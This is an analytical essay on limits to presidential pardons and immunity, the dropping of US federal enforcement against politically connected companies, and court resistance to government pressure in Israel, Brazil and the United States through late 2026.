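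Trump has claimed that many of Biden's pardons are void because staff signed them with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. The Constitution does not require a president to sign a pardon by hand, and in 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a president may have staff sign a bill with an autopen.

In November 2025 Trump pardoned 77 named people who had worked on the false elector slates in 2020, including his former lawyers Rudy Giuliani, Sidney Powell and John Eastman and his former chief of staff Mark Meadows. The proclamation also covered any other citizen for the same kind of conduct, but excluded Trump himself. Trump wrote that he was ending a grave national injustice and continuing a process of reconciliation. None of the people he named faced federal charges at the time, so the pardon mainly prevented a future administration from charging them.

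Smith's indictment had described several unnamed co-conspirators in the elector plan. Trump had escaped that case by winning an election, which his helpers could not do. By November 2025 the five-year limitation period for what they did in late 2020 had nearly expired, so the pardon was partly symbolic, but future helpers could notice it. Unlike a decision not to prosecute, it is also permanent, because no later president can revoke a valid pardon once the recipient has accepted it.

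### What a pardon leaves exposed

Presidents can pardon only federal offenses. In December 2025 Trump announced a pardon for Tina Peters, a former county clerk in Colorado whom a state court had sentenced to nine years for letting an unauthorized person copy data from voting machines. Colorado officials replied that he had no power over a state conviction. That same month a Wisconsin judge ordered two of the men covered by the elector pardon, Jim Troupis and Mike Roman, to stand trial on state forgery charges. Georgia's prosecutor had dropped a larger case in November, but he made that decision under state law.

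State law sometimes gives a president's allies further protection. Federal and state governments can normally each punish the same act, but New York generally barred a second prosecution after a federal one. This rule ended a state mortgage fraud case against Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, who had already been prosecuted federally and whom Trump pardoned in 2020. New York has since narrowed the rule for the president's associates. The rule does not apply when a pardon comes before any federal trial, because there has been no first prosecution, so in this respect an ally is better off if the president waits until after the trial to pardon them.

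A president cannot pardon future acts. Someone who accepts a pardon and then lies to federal investigators has committed a new offense, which the pardon does not cover. If a president could pardon future acts, he could suspend the criminal law for his friends, a power that the English Parliament took from its kings in 1689.

An American pardon also does not bind foreign prosecutors or cancel most private claims. In 2023 a jury ordered Giuliani to pay two Georgia election workers $148 million for defaming them, a debt Trump could not have pardoned. New York disbarred Giuliani in 2024, and the pardon did not restore his license.

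### Is a promised pardon a crime?

In 2019 the *Washington Post* reported that Trump had told officials he would pardon them if they broke the law to build his border wall faster. A White House official said he had been joking. The same year, Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, concluded that evidence supported the inference that Trump wanted Manafort to expect a pardon, which would make cooperating with prosecutors unnecessary. Trump's side denied offering pardons for silence.

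Promising a pardon can fit several ordinary offenses. If the president exchanges a pardon for money, the text of federal bribery law covers it. Offering a pardon in exchange for a witness's silence looks like obstruction of justice. A president who encourages someone to commit a crime by promising a pardon afterwards may be part of a conspiracy.

Scholars disagreed about obstruction even before the 2024 ruling. Alan Dershowitz argued that a president cannot obstruct justice merely by using a power that the constitution gives him. Daniel Hemel and Eric Posner argued that he can if he uses the power corruptly to protect himself or his associates from investigation. The clearest example is a pardon given in exchange for a promise not to incriminate the president. William Barr, who had taken a broad view of presidential power, said at his Senate hearing in 2019 that this would be a crime.

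The ruling makes it much harder to prosecute a president for promising pardons. Pardoning is Roberts's first detailed example of a core power. The Court also held Trump immune for threatening to dismiss the acting attorney general, though he never did so, and it could treat a promise to pardon the same way. Sotomayor wrote that a president who takes a bribe for a pardon is now immune. But in a footnote on bribery, Roberts let prosecutors prove what a president received for an official act and made no exception for pardons, so prosecution may still be possible. No court has decided whether a president can be prosecuted for selling a pardon.

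The people around the president have much less protection. Federal prosecutors spent years investigating whether donations had bought Bill Clinton's 2001 pardon of Marc Rich, a commodities trader who had fled abroad before his trial, but they closed the inquiry without charging anyone. In a similar case, a future administration could still charge a donor or go-between unless the pardon also covered the bribe, which it could do if the bribe came first. State prosecutors could charge any state offense that the promise of a pardon encouraged. Congress could impeach the president, since the Constitution names bribery as a ground, but the Senate can convict only with a two-thirds vote.

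Accepting the promise is also risky. No court would enforce it, and the president must still be in office and friendly after the crime to grant the pardon. Asking for the promise also damages the helper's best defense, because he can hardly say he thought the act was lawful if he first arranged a pardon for it.

### An executive who does the president a favor

Suppose a president seeking re-election asks the head of a California software company to break into a rival candidate's email, and the executive does it. He has violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's computer crime law. The emails are stored in Ireland, so he may have broken Irish law too.

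If the president asked as a candidate, the request should count as unofficial. But he could say he was looking for foreign interference in the election, and the judge could not ask whether that was his real motive. The table assumes that a court accepts the request as official and that the president then pardons the executive.

| Possible case | Does the president's immunity block it? | Does the executive's pardon block it? |
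|---|---|---|
| Federal charge against the president | Yes, unless prosecutors overcome the presumption | No |
| Federal charge against the executive for the break-in | No, though he may try to exclude some evidence | Yes |
| California charge against the executive | No | No |
| Lawsuit by the rival against the executive | No | No |
| Irish charge against the executive | No | No |
| Federal charge against the executive for lying after the pardon | No | No |

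The executive would face every case in the table except the one against the president if he had no pardon. With the pardon, his biggest remaining risk is probably prosecution by California. Californians elect their attorney general and district attorneys, so the president cannot dismiss them or order them to drop the case. The executive could try to move the case to federal court by claiming that he acted under a federal officer, which is similar to what Trump is trying in New York. A federal judge might then accept that federal authority excused him. If not, he would still be on trial for a state crime, which the president cannot pardon.

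## The United States: enforcement dropped against allied companies

An American president can pardon crimes, but much of a large company's legal risk comes from civil lawsuits and fines brought by federal agencies. An allied company doesn't need a pardon if the agency drops its case. According to Common Dreams' *Report Details How Trump Has Handed Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card to Wall Street*, Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes Donald Trump, counted 212 canceled enforcement actions against 205 companies by October 2026. It found that 90 of the companies had ties to Trump. The ties don't prove favoritism, because Trump also changed enforcement policy in ways that helped companies with no connection to him.

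### The agencies and the protection they lost

The Justice Department brings criminal charges and many civil suits, including suits to stop mergers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises financial markets. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer law for banks and lenders. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles union disputes, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles discrimination at work.

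The Justice Department never had legal independence, because the president can dismiss the attorney general at any time. The FTC did, under a 1914 law that gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court upheld this limit because it thought the FTC worked more like a court or a legislature than an executive department, as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains. Congress then created other agencies on the same model. The Court later narrowed the precedent, and in 2020 it let the president dismiss the CFPB's director at will.

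In January 2025 Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the NLRB. In March he dismissed both Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". Wilcox's removal left the labor board without a quorum for most of the year, so it could not decide cases against any employer.

The Supreme Court let Trump keep Wilcox and another official out of office while their lawsuits continued, but said the Federal Reserve was different (Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*). On 29 June 2026 it decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The decision expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026)). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that such officials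 "exercise the president's power, not their own". Justice Sotomayor answered that the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully into a license to defy them (Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026)).

The ruling leaves room for protection at bodies that exercise no executive power. Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, not agencies such as the EEOC (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

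Most of the retreat from enforcement came before *Slaughter*, so the ruling explains little of it. The Justice Department and the CFPB, whose heads Trump could already dismiss, accounted for 98 of the 159 canceled or frozen actions that Public Citizen had counted by January 2026. The ruling may matter more in future, because a commissioner who fears dismissal has a reason not to open a case against the president's friend, and such counts miss cases that were never opened. But it also lets the next president dismiss Trump's commissioners on his first day. Fidesz gave its loyalists in Hungary long terms so that they would stay in office after an election defeat, but long terms no longer provide that protection at the FTC.

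### What the trackers count

Public Citizen's tracker covers investigations, lawsuits and other measures against companies that Trump inherited from Joe Biden. The group collects them from court filings, company disclosures and news reports. Claypool (2026), in *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, separates canceled actions from frozen ones, which may resume. Counting both, he found 166 companies that had benefited by January 2026, and 55 of them, a third, had ties to the administration:

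- 31 had donated to Trump's inauguration or his White House ballroom.
- 17 had insider connections, such as a former employee who now held office.
- 12 had hired lobbyists close to the administration.
- 10 did business with Trump's private companies.
- 9 had made campaign contributions, or their executives had.

Some companies appear under several headings, and some of the ties are weak. Bank of America's entry, for example, lists a $500,000 donation to the inauguration, but also loans it had made to Howard Lutnick, now Trump's commerce secretary. By October the share with ties had risen to 44 percent. Common Dreams' *Big Payback* reports that companies on the list had given or pledged $210.5 million to political committees supporting Trump and other Republicans.

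Claypool acknowledges that an investigation doesn't prove a company broke the law, and that another administration might have closed some of these cases too. A bigger problem is that the 44 percent has no comparison group. Large companies often donate to inaugurations, so we need to know what share of the companies still facing enforcement had similar ties.

Common Dreams' *With Dropped Enforcement, Trump Accused of 'Inviting a Corporate Crime Spree'* (2025) reports Public Citizen's March 2025 figures on 361 companies facing federal action, 56 of which had close ties to the administration. The government had halted or moved to drop cases against 17 of those 56 (30 percent) and 72 of the other 305 (24 percent). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The figures are also early, from a time when agencies were freezing whole categories of cases.

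The SEC dropped its case against the crypto exchange Coinbase in February 2025, five months before the White House announced the ballroom. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Apple and Meta Donated Millions to Trump's Ballroom* (2026) nevertheless says that Coinbase donated to the ballroom while the case was pending. The donation might have been a reward for dropping the case, but it can't have been an advance payment unless someone had promised it earlier.

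Claypool's estimate that at least 18 companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties has a similar weakness. He attributes 58 percent of that total to Ripple, a crypto company that gave $4.9 million to the inauguration. Biden's SEC had sought $1.95 billion from Ripple, and the company owed only $125 million. But a federal judge had set that lower figure in August 2024, when Biden was still president.

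A donation doesn't guarantee protection from enforcement, though it may make enforcement less likely. In January 2026, Public Citizen's *Tracker* listed open federal suits against Amazon, Apple and Adobe, although each company or its chief executive had given $1 million to the inauguration. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over how it enrolled customers in Prime.

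### Coinbase and Binance

The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating as an exchange, broker and clearing agency without registering. In March 2024 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The SEC dismissed it on 27 February 2025, saying that the dismissal would help it reform its approach to crypto and did not reflect any assessment of the merits. Earlier that month, the Justice Department had likewise said that its order to drop the Eric Adams case did not reflect a view of the evidence. Coinbase had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and hired Chris LaCivita, co-manager of Trump's 2024 campaign, as an adviser.

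Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, had a more serious record. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to federal crimes that included violating sanctions and anti-money-laundering law, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering and served four months in prison. The SEC had separately brought 13 civil charges. It dropped them on 29 May 2025, citing its discretion and its new crypto policy.

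Four weeks earlier, a partner of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, had announced that an Abu Dhabi fund would invest $2 billion in Binance using World Liberty's digital dollar. World Liberty could earn interest on the reserves behind those coins. According to Claypool, Zhao hired a friend of Donald Trump Jr. to lobby for a pardon. President Trump granted the pardon in October 2025. The White House said the Biden administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a war on cryptocurrency, and Trump said he didn't know who Zhao was.

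Mother Jones' *Trump's SEC Is Going After Fewer Wall Street Crimes* (2026) says the pardon covered both Zhao and Binance, but Claypool's entry mentions only Zhao.

The SEC's new policy on when crypto companies must register can't explain the pardon, because Zhao had admitted a crime under banking law. He had already served his sentence, but the pardon removed a conviction that could get in the way of running a regulated business.

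Trump has also given clemency to business figures outside crypto. Trevor Milton, who founded the truck maker Nikola, was sentenced to four years in prison for defrauding investors. He and his wife gave more than $1.8 million to Trump's re-election effort. Trump pardoned him in March 2025, while prosecutors were asking a judge to make him pay about $660 million in restitution. The pardon kept Milton out of prison and ended his victims' chance of receiving that restitution.

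In December 2025 Trump pardoned Timothy Leiweke, the former head of the venue company Oak View Group, whom prosecutors had accused of rigging the bidding for a university arena. Oak View had given $250,000 to Trump's inauguration. Trump's own Justice Department, not Biden's, had indicted Leiweke five months before the pardon.

### SpaceX and Elon Musk's other liabilities

In August 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, of refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had told applicants that export-control law required it to hire only citizens and permanent residents, but the department said the law did not require this. SpaceX challenged the department's administrative judges as unconstitutional, and that November a federal court in Texas halted the department's case.

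In February 2025 the department told the Texas court that it would drop the SpaceX case for good. Musk had spent more than $290 million to help elect Trump and was then leading the administration's cost-cutting effort. The case might have ended anyway, because it faced some legal problems and the administration had little sympathy for refugees seeking work. But of eight companies' cases that had stopped at the department's Civil Rights Division by early March, the department had moved to dismiss only SpaceX's.

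In April 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that Musk and his companies faced at least 65 actual or potential actions at 11 federal agencies when Trump was inaugurated. The staff estimated that they stood to avoid $2.37 billion in possible penalties, counting only the actions for which it could estimate one. About half of that came from possible claims over Tesla's statements about its driver-assistance software.

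The $2.37 billion total doesn't account for the probability that Musk would have to pay. If that was 20 percent for every action, the expected sanction was about $470 million. The staff left out actions they couldn't put a dollar figure on, so the true figure may be higher. Musk was worth more than $300 billion, so even the full $2.37 billion would have cost him less than 1 percent of his wealth. Regulators' power to stop a rocket launch or recall a car probably worried him more than the fines did.

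By October 2026 Public Citizen had counted eight canceled enforcement actions involving Musk, Tesla and SpaceX. Some of the decisions came after Musk broke publicly with Trump in June 2025. He later returned to Trump's side.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

On 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump took office, the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. It argued that the deal would leave HPE and one competitor in control of most of the American market for business wireless networks. In late June, less than two weeks before trial, the department settled. HPE had to sell a small networking business and license some of Juniper's software.

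HPE had given $250,000 to the inauguration and hired two Trump allies, Mike Davis and Arthur Schwartz, to argue for the merger. In July the department fired two deputies of Gail Slater, the head of its Antitrust Division. One of them, Roger Alford, then accused senior officials of letting well-connected lobbyists override the division. The department said it had settled the case on its merits, and supporters of the deal argued that a stronger HPE could compete better with China's Huawei. Slater lost her job in February 2026, after what The Economic Populist's *One Year In* calls an ugly feud over corporate lobbying.

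This is the best documented of the four cases because an official who had worked on it publicly described the alleged influence. He had just lost his job, which gives him a motive to make the allegation, but he had also seen what happened through his work.

### Policy, weak cases or favor

Some of the dropped cases were weak ones inherited from the previous administration. The FTC dropped its challenge to Microsoft's purchase of Activision only after courts had refused to block the deal. But Trump's own officials filed the cases against HPE and Leiweke. Zhao had already pleaded guilty, and a judge had let most of the Coinbase case proceed.

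Policy accounts for much more of the drop in enforcement. The CFPB froze all its investigations and lawsuits in February 2025. It had averaged about 30 enforcement actions a year before 2025, but under Trump it had begun two by November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Report Outlines How Trump CFPB Gave 'Corporate Pardons' to Companies*. At the SEC, total settlements fell by 45 percent in the 2025 fiscal year (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026)). Polluters without political connections benefited too, since the government took fewer polluters to court than in the first year of earlier administrations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Enforcement of Polluters Has Dropped Under Trump* (2026).

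Before Trump returned to office, two Republican commissioners had objected to several of the SEC's crypto cases. They had also opposed its cases against a group of lenders outside crypto, and the SEC retreated from those as well (Thomson Reuters, 2025). We would expect this if the commissioners were acting on views they already held.

A *New York Times* analysis from late 2025 gives the best evidence of favor. The SEC had inherited 23 crypto cases and eased 14 of them, as Benzinga's *Trump-Appointed SEC Chair Leads Crypto Policy Pivot, But Not Everyone's A Fan* reports. Figures in a summary by AllMind AI show how companies with and without known ties to Trump fared:

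| | Dismissed | Frozen or settled | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ties to Trump | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| No known ties | 2 | 4 | 9 |

All eight companies with ties got some relief, compared with six of the other 15. If the SEC had picked the 14 cases at random, the chance of that result would be about 0.6 percent. However, the SEC said it would keep pursuing fraud, and in December 2025 it brought new crypto fraud charges, according to White & Case's *SEC FY 2025 Review*. If the allied companies had mostly failed to register and the others had mostly cheated investors, an honest change of policy could produce the same result. The *Times* found no evidence of direct pressure on the agency, according to Particle.news' *SEC Retreats From Crypto Enforcement Under Trump, NYT Finds*.

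A new policy can also be a favor. Treating every crypto company alike would still reward Trump's allies, because his family owns a crypto business and the industry's executives were among his large donors.

The Justice Department treated foreign bribery cases involving a Trump donor and a Trump enemy differently. In February 2025 Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials to win business. In April the department dropped a case against two former executives of Cognizant, a technology company that had given $50,000 to Trump's inauguration. A week later it decided to continue a case against executives of Smartmatic, the voting-machine company at the center of Trump's false claims about the 2020 election (Bloomberg Government's *US Advances Smartmatic Overseas Bribery Case Despite Trump Order*).

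That summer, the Justice Department issued new guidelines directing prosecutors to concentrate on individuals rather than corporations. It then charged Smartmatic itself, and Lawfare found the indictment otherwise almost unchanged. In March 2026, Smartmatic's parent company asked a judge to dismiss the charges as vindictive. Prosecutors answered in the *Government's Response in Opposition to SGO's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that career staff had run the case since the Biden administration and had discussed a settlement with the company before charging it. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but the guidelines alone don't explain why the department was stricter with Smartmatic than they suggested.

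A proper test would compare similar cases at the same agency and stage of proceedings. It would measure the companies' politics before the election, so that later donations didn't count. It would also track both allied and other companies through a change of president, so that a policy affecting both groups equally would not affect the comparison.

In *Partisan bias in securities enforcement*, Steel used such a design to study the SEC under earlier administrations. When control of the agency passed from Barack Obama's appointees to Trump's in his first term, a typical increase in a company's political alignment with the SEC made enforcement about 19 to 23 percent less likely. Differences between industries did not seem to explain this. Steel found bias where the appointees had a veto, but little or none in decisions to open investigations, which career staff could make without the appointees'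 approval.

Pandey, Shen and Wu, in *Partisan Regulatory Actions*, found nearly the reverse. In their data, the SEC was more likely to investigate companies at odds with its politics but no more likely to bring an accounting enforcement action against them, though the penalties were harsher when it did. Both studies found that politics mattered at an agency then regarded as independent, but they disagree about the stage at which it mattered. Neither covers Trump's second term.

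### Enforcement beyond the president's control

State attorneys general took over some of the abandoned work. Oregon sued Coinbase in April 2025, two months after the SEC dropped its case. That May, New York sued the bank Capital One over savings accounts that were also the subject of a CFPB lawsuit, which had accused the bank of costing customers more than $2 billion in interest. Capital One later settled a private class action for $425 million, about a fifth of the alleged loss, after a judge had rejected an earlier version of the deal.

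Judges can sometimes refuse a lenient settlement. In 2025 the judge in the Ripple case turned down a joint request from the company and the SEC to cut the $125 million penalty to $50 million. In the HPE case, a federal judge must decide whether the settlement serves the public interest, and in November 2025 he let state attorneys general join the proceedings to question how it came about. But HPE had already completed the purchase in July, and separating merged companies is much harder than blocking a merger.

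European regulators fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025 under the EU's digital competition law. That December, they fined Musk's social network X €120 million under the EU's rules for online platforms. Apple's chief executive, Meta and Musk had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Trump has threatened tariffs over such fines, but he can't dismiss the regulators who impose the fines.

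Common Dreams' *Trump's 'Pay-to-Play' Corruption Driving Up Costs for Working Families, Report Shows* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan to investigate the president's dealings. Congress can demand documents and testimony, but only the executive branch can bring federal charges. The next administration could reopen an investigation that an agency merely closed, if the statute of limitations hasn't expired, but it could not refile the SEC's claims against Coinbase or Binance, which the agency dismissed with prejudice.

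## Courts that resisted: Israel, Brazil and the United States

American judges could do little about the cases that Trump's agencies dropped, but they had more success when his administration tried to punish its opponents. Israel's Supreme Court has blocked several attempts to weaken the checks on the government, and Brazil's convicted a former president of plotting a coup. All three countries held elections in late 2026, and the results will affect how long these decisions last.

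### Israel: a plan that needed only a simple majority

Israel's courts looked easy to capture. Its parliament, the Knesset, has one chamber and can amend most of the Basic Laws, which serve in place of a constitution, by a simple majority. Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition held 64 of the 120 seats when it took office at the end of 2022. In January 2023 his justice minister, Yariv Levin, proposed giving the coalition control over the choice of judges and making it much harder for the Supreme Court to annul laws. He also proposed letting 61 Knesset members override the Court if it still annulled one.

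A committee of nine chose Israel's judges: three Supreme Court justices, two lawyers from the Bar Association, two ministers and two members of the Knesset. Appointing a Supreme Court justice took seven votes, so the judges and the coalition could each block the other's candidates. Levin overstated the judges' power when he complained that they were choosing their own successors. They had only a veto, though few democracies give sitting judges even that.

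Hundreds of thousands of Israelis protested week after week, and thousands of military reservists threatened to stop volunteering for duty. In March the defense minister, Yoav Gallant, called for a pause, and Netanyahu announced that he was firing him. Crowds filled the streets that night, and the main trade union federation called a general strike. Netanyahu suspended the plan within a day, and Gallant kept his job.

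In July 2023 the coalition passed one part of the plan, an amendment to a Basic Law that stopped courts from annulling decisions by the cabinet or ministers on the ground that they were unreasonable. The vote was 64 to 0, with the opposition boycotting. In January the Supreme Court had relied partly on that ground to make Netanyahu remove Aryeh Deri, a party leader with a recent conviction for tax offenses, from the cabinet. Anyone challenging the dismissal of an attorney general would probably have used it too.

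All 15 justices heard the case against the amendment, and on 1 January 2024 they annulled it by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the 15 said that the Court may review a Basic Law in extreme cases. They reasoned that the Knesset's power to write Basic Laws does not allow it to destroy Israel's character as a Jewish and democratic state. Two of the eight had retired in October and could still vote only because departing justices have three months to finish their cases. If the judgment had come a few weeks later, the amendment would have survived by seven votes to six.

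Orbán's constitution settled the question in Hungary, but no Israeli text did, and critics object that the Court gave itself the last word on its own powers. The objection is serious, but if the Court had accepted it, 64 politicians could have removed any legal limit on themselves by an ordinary vote.

In March 2025 the coalition passed another amendment on judicial selection. It replaces the Bar Association's two lawyers with one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition, so politicians and their nominees will hold six of the nine seats. A Supreme Court appointment will need five votes, including at least one from each political camp, but no judge's vote will be required. This is milder than Levin's first plan and Fidesz's rule in Hungary because the opposition keeps a veto. However, if the two camps cannot agree for a year, each can propose its own candidates, which could fill the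 Court with partisans from both sides.

All 11 sitting justices heard petitions against the 2025 amendment in June 2026. According to JNS's *Israeli High Court hears petitions against law reshaping judicial selection committee*, the Knesset's lawyer argued that elected officials should have more say in appointing judges who intervene so much in public disputes. Supporters of the law had also cited alleged corruption in the Bar Association, and Justice Ofer Grosskopf asked whether politicians should be removed from the committee too if corruption among them were proven. In a later filing, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing*, the Knesset said that greater public trust and a more diverse judiciary could justify lower professional standards. The law is due to take effect after the next election, when the new committee would have four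 of the Court's 15 seats to fill.

### The attorney general and Netanyahu's trial

Israel's attorney general advises the government and also heads the prosecution service. In August 2025 the cabinet voted to dismiss Gali Baharav-Miara, whose prosecutors were trying Netanyahu for corruption. It had replaced the usual dismissal procedure, which involves an independent committee, with one run by ministers. The Supreme Court froze the decision the same day and annulled it in December. This ruling probably mattered more than the one on reasonableness to anyone in the governing circle who feared prosecution, because a new attorney general could have dropped cases without changing any law.

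The justices do not always agree with Baharav-Miara. In June 2026 they unanimously rejected her objections to Netanyahu's choice for head of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and let him take office, as Ynet's *Roman Gofman cleared to become Mossad chief after High Court rejects petitions* reported.

That same month the cabinet passed a resolution refusing to respect an interim order of the Court. The dispute concerned the Second Authority, which regulates commercial broadcasters and must approve a proposed sale of Channel 13 to a group led by a critic of the government. Sharon, in *High Court annuls controversial government appointments to broadcast regulator*, calls the resolution unprecedented. In September the justices unanimously annulled three of the government's appointments. One was of the regulator's chair, a witness in Netanyahu's trial, whose appointment violated the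 prime minister's conflict-of-interest agreement. The communications minister, Shlomo Karhi, replied that the Court had no authority to annul the appointments and that a new right-wing coalition would restrict its powers.

Netanyahu has been on trial since 2020. Prosecutors accuse him of helping the telecommunications company Bezeq in return for favorable news coverage, negotiating a similar deal with a newspaper owner, and accepting expensive gifts from wealthy friends. He denies all of it. In November 2025, before any verdict, he asked President Isaac Herzog for a pardon.

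On 25 November 2026 the judges suggested that prosecutors drop the bribery charge in the Bezeq case, reconsider the newspaper case and settle the gifts case. Netanyahu declared that the case had collapsed. Israel National News' *Despite trial development* says that he will not withdraw his pardon request for now, and that his associates would consider a settlement only on very lenient terms. Four days later Herzog was again trying to mediate, according to i24NEWS's *Decisions ahead for Netanyahu and the prosecution, but the outcome matters less* (2026).

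The judges' advice is poor evidence that Netanyahu had intimidated them. They had already told prosecutors in 2023 that bribery would be hard to prove, and an independent court should say when a charge is weak. The prosecution can still insist on a verdict, which it could not do under an attorney general Netanyahu had chosen.

In the October 2026 election, Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats, the opposition 48 and two Arab-led parties 19, according to The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026). Netanyahu stayed on as caretaker prime minister without a majority, so he cannot count on passing the restrictions Karhi promised. A caretaker government formally keeps its powers but has "a duty of restraint", the legal scholar Guy Lurie explains in Arab News' *Netanyahu set to remain caretaker after inconclusive Israeli election*. Netanyahu's opponents have proposed a bill under which an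 indictment could disqualify a prime minister, which he calls a tool for political elimination. Because his own trial is still running, the bill is open to the same criticism as Tisza's term limit, which currently excludes only Orbán.

### Brazil: the conviction of a former president

Augusto Aras, the loyalist whom Jair Bolsonaro appointed as Brazil's chief prosecutor, never charged him. But the Supreme Court did not depend entirely on Aras, because its president had opened an inquiry in March 2019 without a request from prosecutors. He cited threats and false claims about the justices, and put Justice Alexandre de Moraes in charge. The full Court upheld the inquiry by ten votes to one in 2020, and Moraes later supervised related investigations of Bolsonaro and his circle.

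The electoral court, which runs Brazil's elections, punished Bolsonaro first. Its seven members rotate every few years. In June 2023 they voted five to two to bar him from running for office until 2030. The judges held that he had abused his office and the public media by summoning foreign ambassadors before the 2022 election and telling them, live on state television, that the voting machines were unreliable.

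The criminal case had to wait until Aras left as chief prosecutor in September 2023. His successor, Paulo Gonet, charged Bolsonaro in February 2025. Prosecutors said that Bolsonaro had shown military commanders a draft decree to overturn his defeat, and that his associates had planned to kill Moraes and the incoming president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. They treated the riot of 8 January 2023, when Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, as part of the same plot. The heads of the army and air force, who had refused to take part, testified. In September 2025 a panel of five justices convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. He denies plotting a coup. The Jewish Chronicle's *Anti-Israel president Lula records upset victory in Brazilian election* (2026) notes that he moved to house arrest in March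 2026 because of ill health.

Moraes was an alleged target of the plot, had supervised the investigation and then voted to convict. Bolsonaro's lawyers said that nobody can be victim, investigator and judge in the same case, and asked the Court to remove him from the case, but it refused. The Court's defenders answer that the crimes were against the state, that the police gathered the evidence and Gonet brought the charges, and that a defendant could otherwise get rid of any judge by threatening him. These are good answers to the claim that Moraes ran a private prosecution, but they do not explain why another justice could not have led the case, which would have done the Court little harm. Bolsonaro also had no higher court to appeal to, and the dissenting justice, Luiz Fux, thought the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction over someone who had left office.

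Trump called Bolsonaro's trial a witch hunt. In July 2025 he announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, and his government imposed financial sanctions on Justice Moraes. The justices convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and the US government lifted the sanctions that December.

Brazil's Congress has been a bigger threat to the verdict. Days after the conviction, the lower house passed a constitutional amendment that would have required Congress's permission to prosecute its members. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated against it, and three days later a Senate committee unanimously rejected the amendment. In December both houses passed a bill that would greatly reduce the time Bolsonaro and the rioters spend in prison. Lula vetoed it on 8 January 2026, but Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each house. Bolsonaro's son Flávio then ran for president, promising a full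 amnesty.

Even a friendly president might not have been able to free Bolsonaro with a pardon. In 2022 the Supreme Court sentenced Daniel Silveira, a congressman, to almost nine years in prison for threatening its members and democratic institutions. Bolsonaro, then president, pardoned him the next day. The Court annulled the pardon in 2023 because Bolsonaro had used the power to protect an ally. American courts are much less likely to annul a president's pardon of a friend.

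Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro on 25 October 2026 with almost 52 percent of the vote, but the Congress elected three weeks earlier favors an amnesty for Jair Bolsonaro. Removing a Supreme Court justice takes 54 of the 81 senators, and the conservative coalition has about 50, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Brasil elegeu Congresso que pode conceder anistia a Jair Bolsonaro* (2026). Dozens of requests to remove Justice Moraes are waiting in the Senate, which chooses a new president in February. Álvaro Jorge, a law professor quoted in El País' *Brasil eligió un Congreso que podría amnistiar a Jair Bolsonaro*, says the Senate has never used its power to remove a justice.

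Lula's victory also meant that he was due to nominate four of the 11 justices. La Nación's *El bolsonarismo gana fuerza en el Congreso de Brasil* adds that vacancies have also accumulated at the central bank and the economic regulators. The Senate must approve his choices for the Court, so he may have to compromise. If it approves all four, he will have appointed most of the justices, counting his earlier appointees, and conservatives will find it easier to dismiss the Court as his.

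On the day of the runoff, Justice Cristiano Zanin, formerly Lula's personal lawyer, granted a request from Lula's campaign to extend voting by two hours because of problems with buses. Freitas reports in *Brazil’s Lula completes stunning turnaround to secure election victory* that the order came as polls were closing, and that Flávio Bolsonaro refused to accept the result. Bolsonaro's campaign had also asked for longer voting in some areas, and he lost by about 4.4 million votes. It would still have been better for a justice with no ties to either candidate to rule on the request.

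### The United States: protection for the president's opponents

*Lost, Not Stolen* (2022), a review by eight conservatives including former federal judges and senators, counted 64 lawsuits that Trump and his supporters filed over the 2020 election results. It found that they won one, which involved too few votes to change the outcome. Judges Trump had appointed rejected some of the claims. They had little difficulty doing so, because his lawyers offered almost no evidence of fraud and state officials from both parties had certified the counts.

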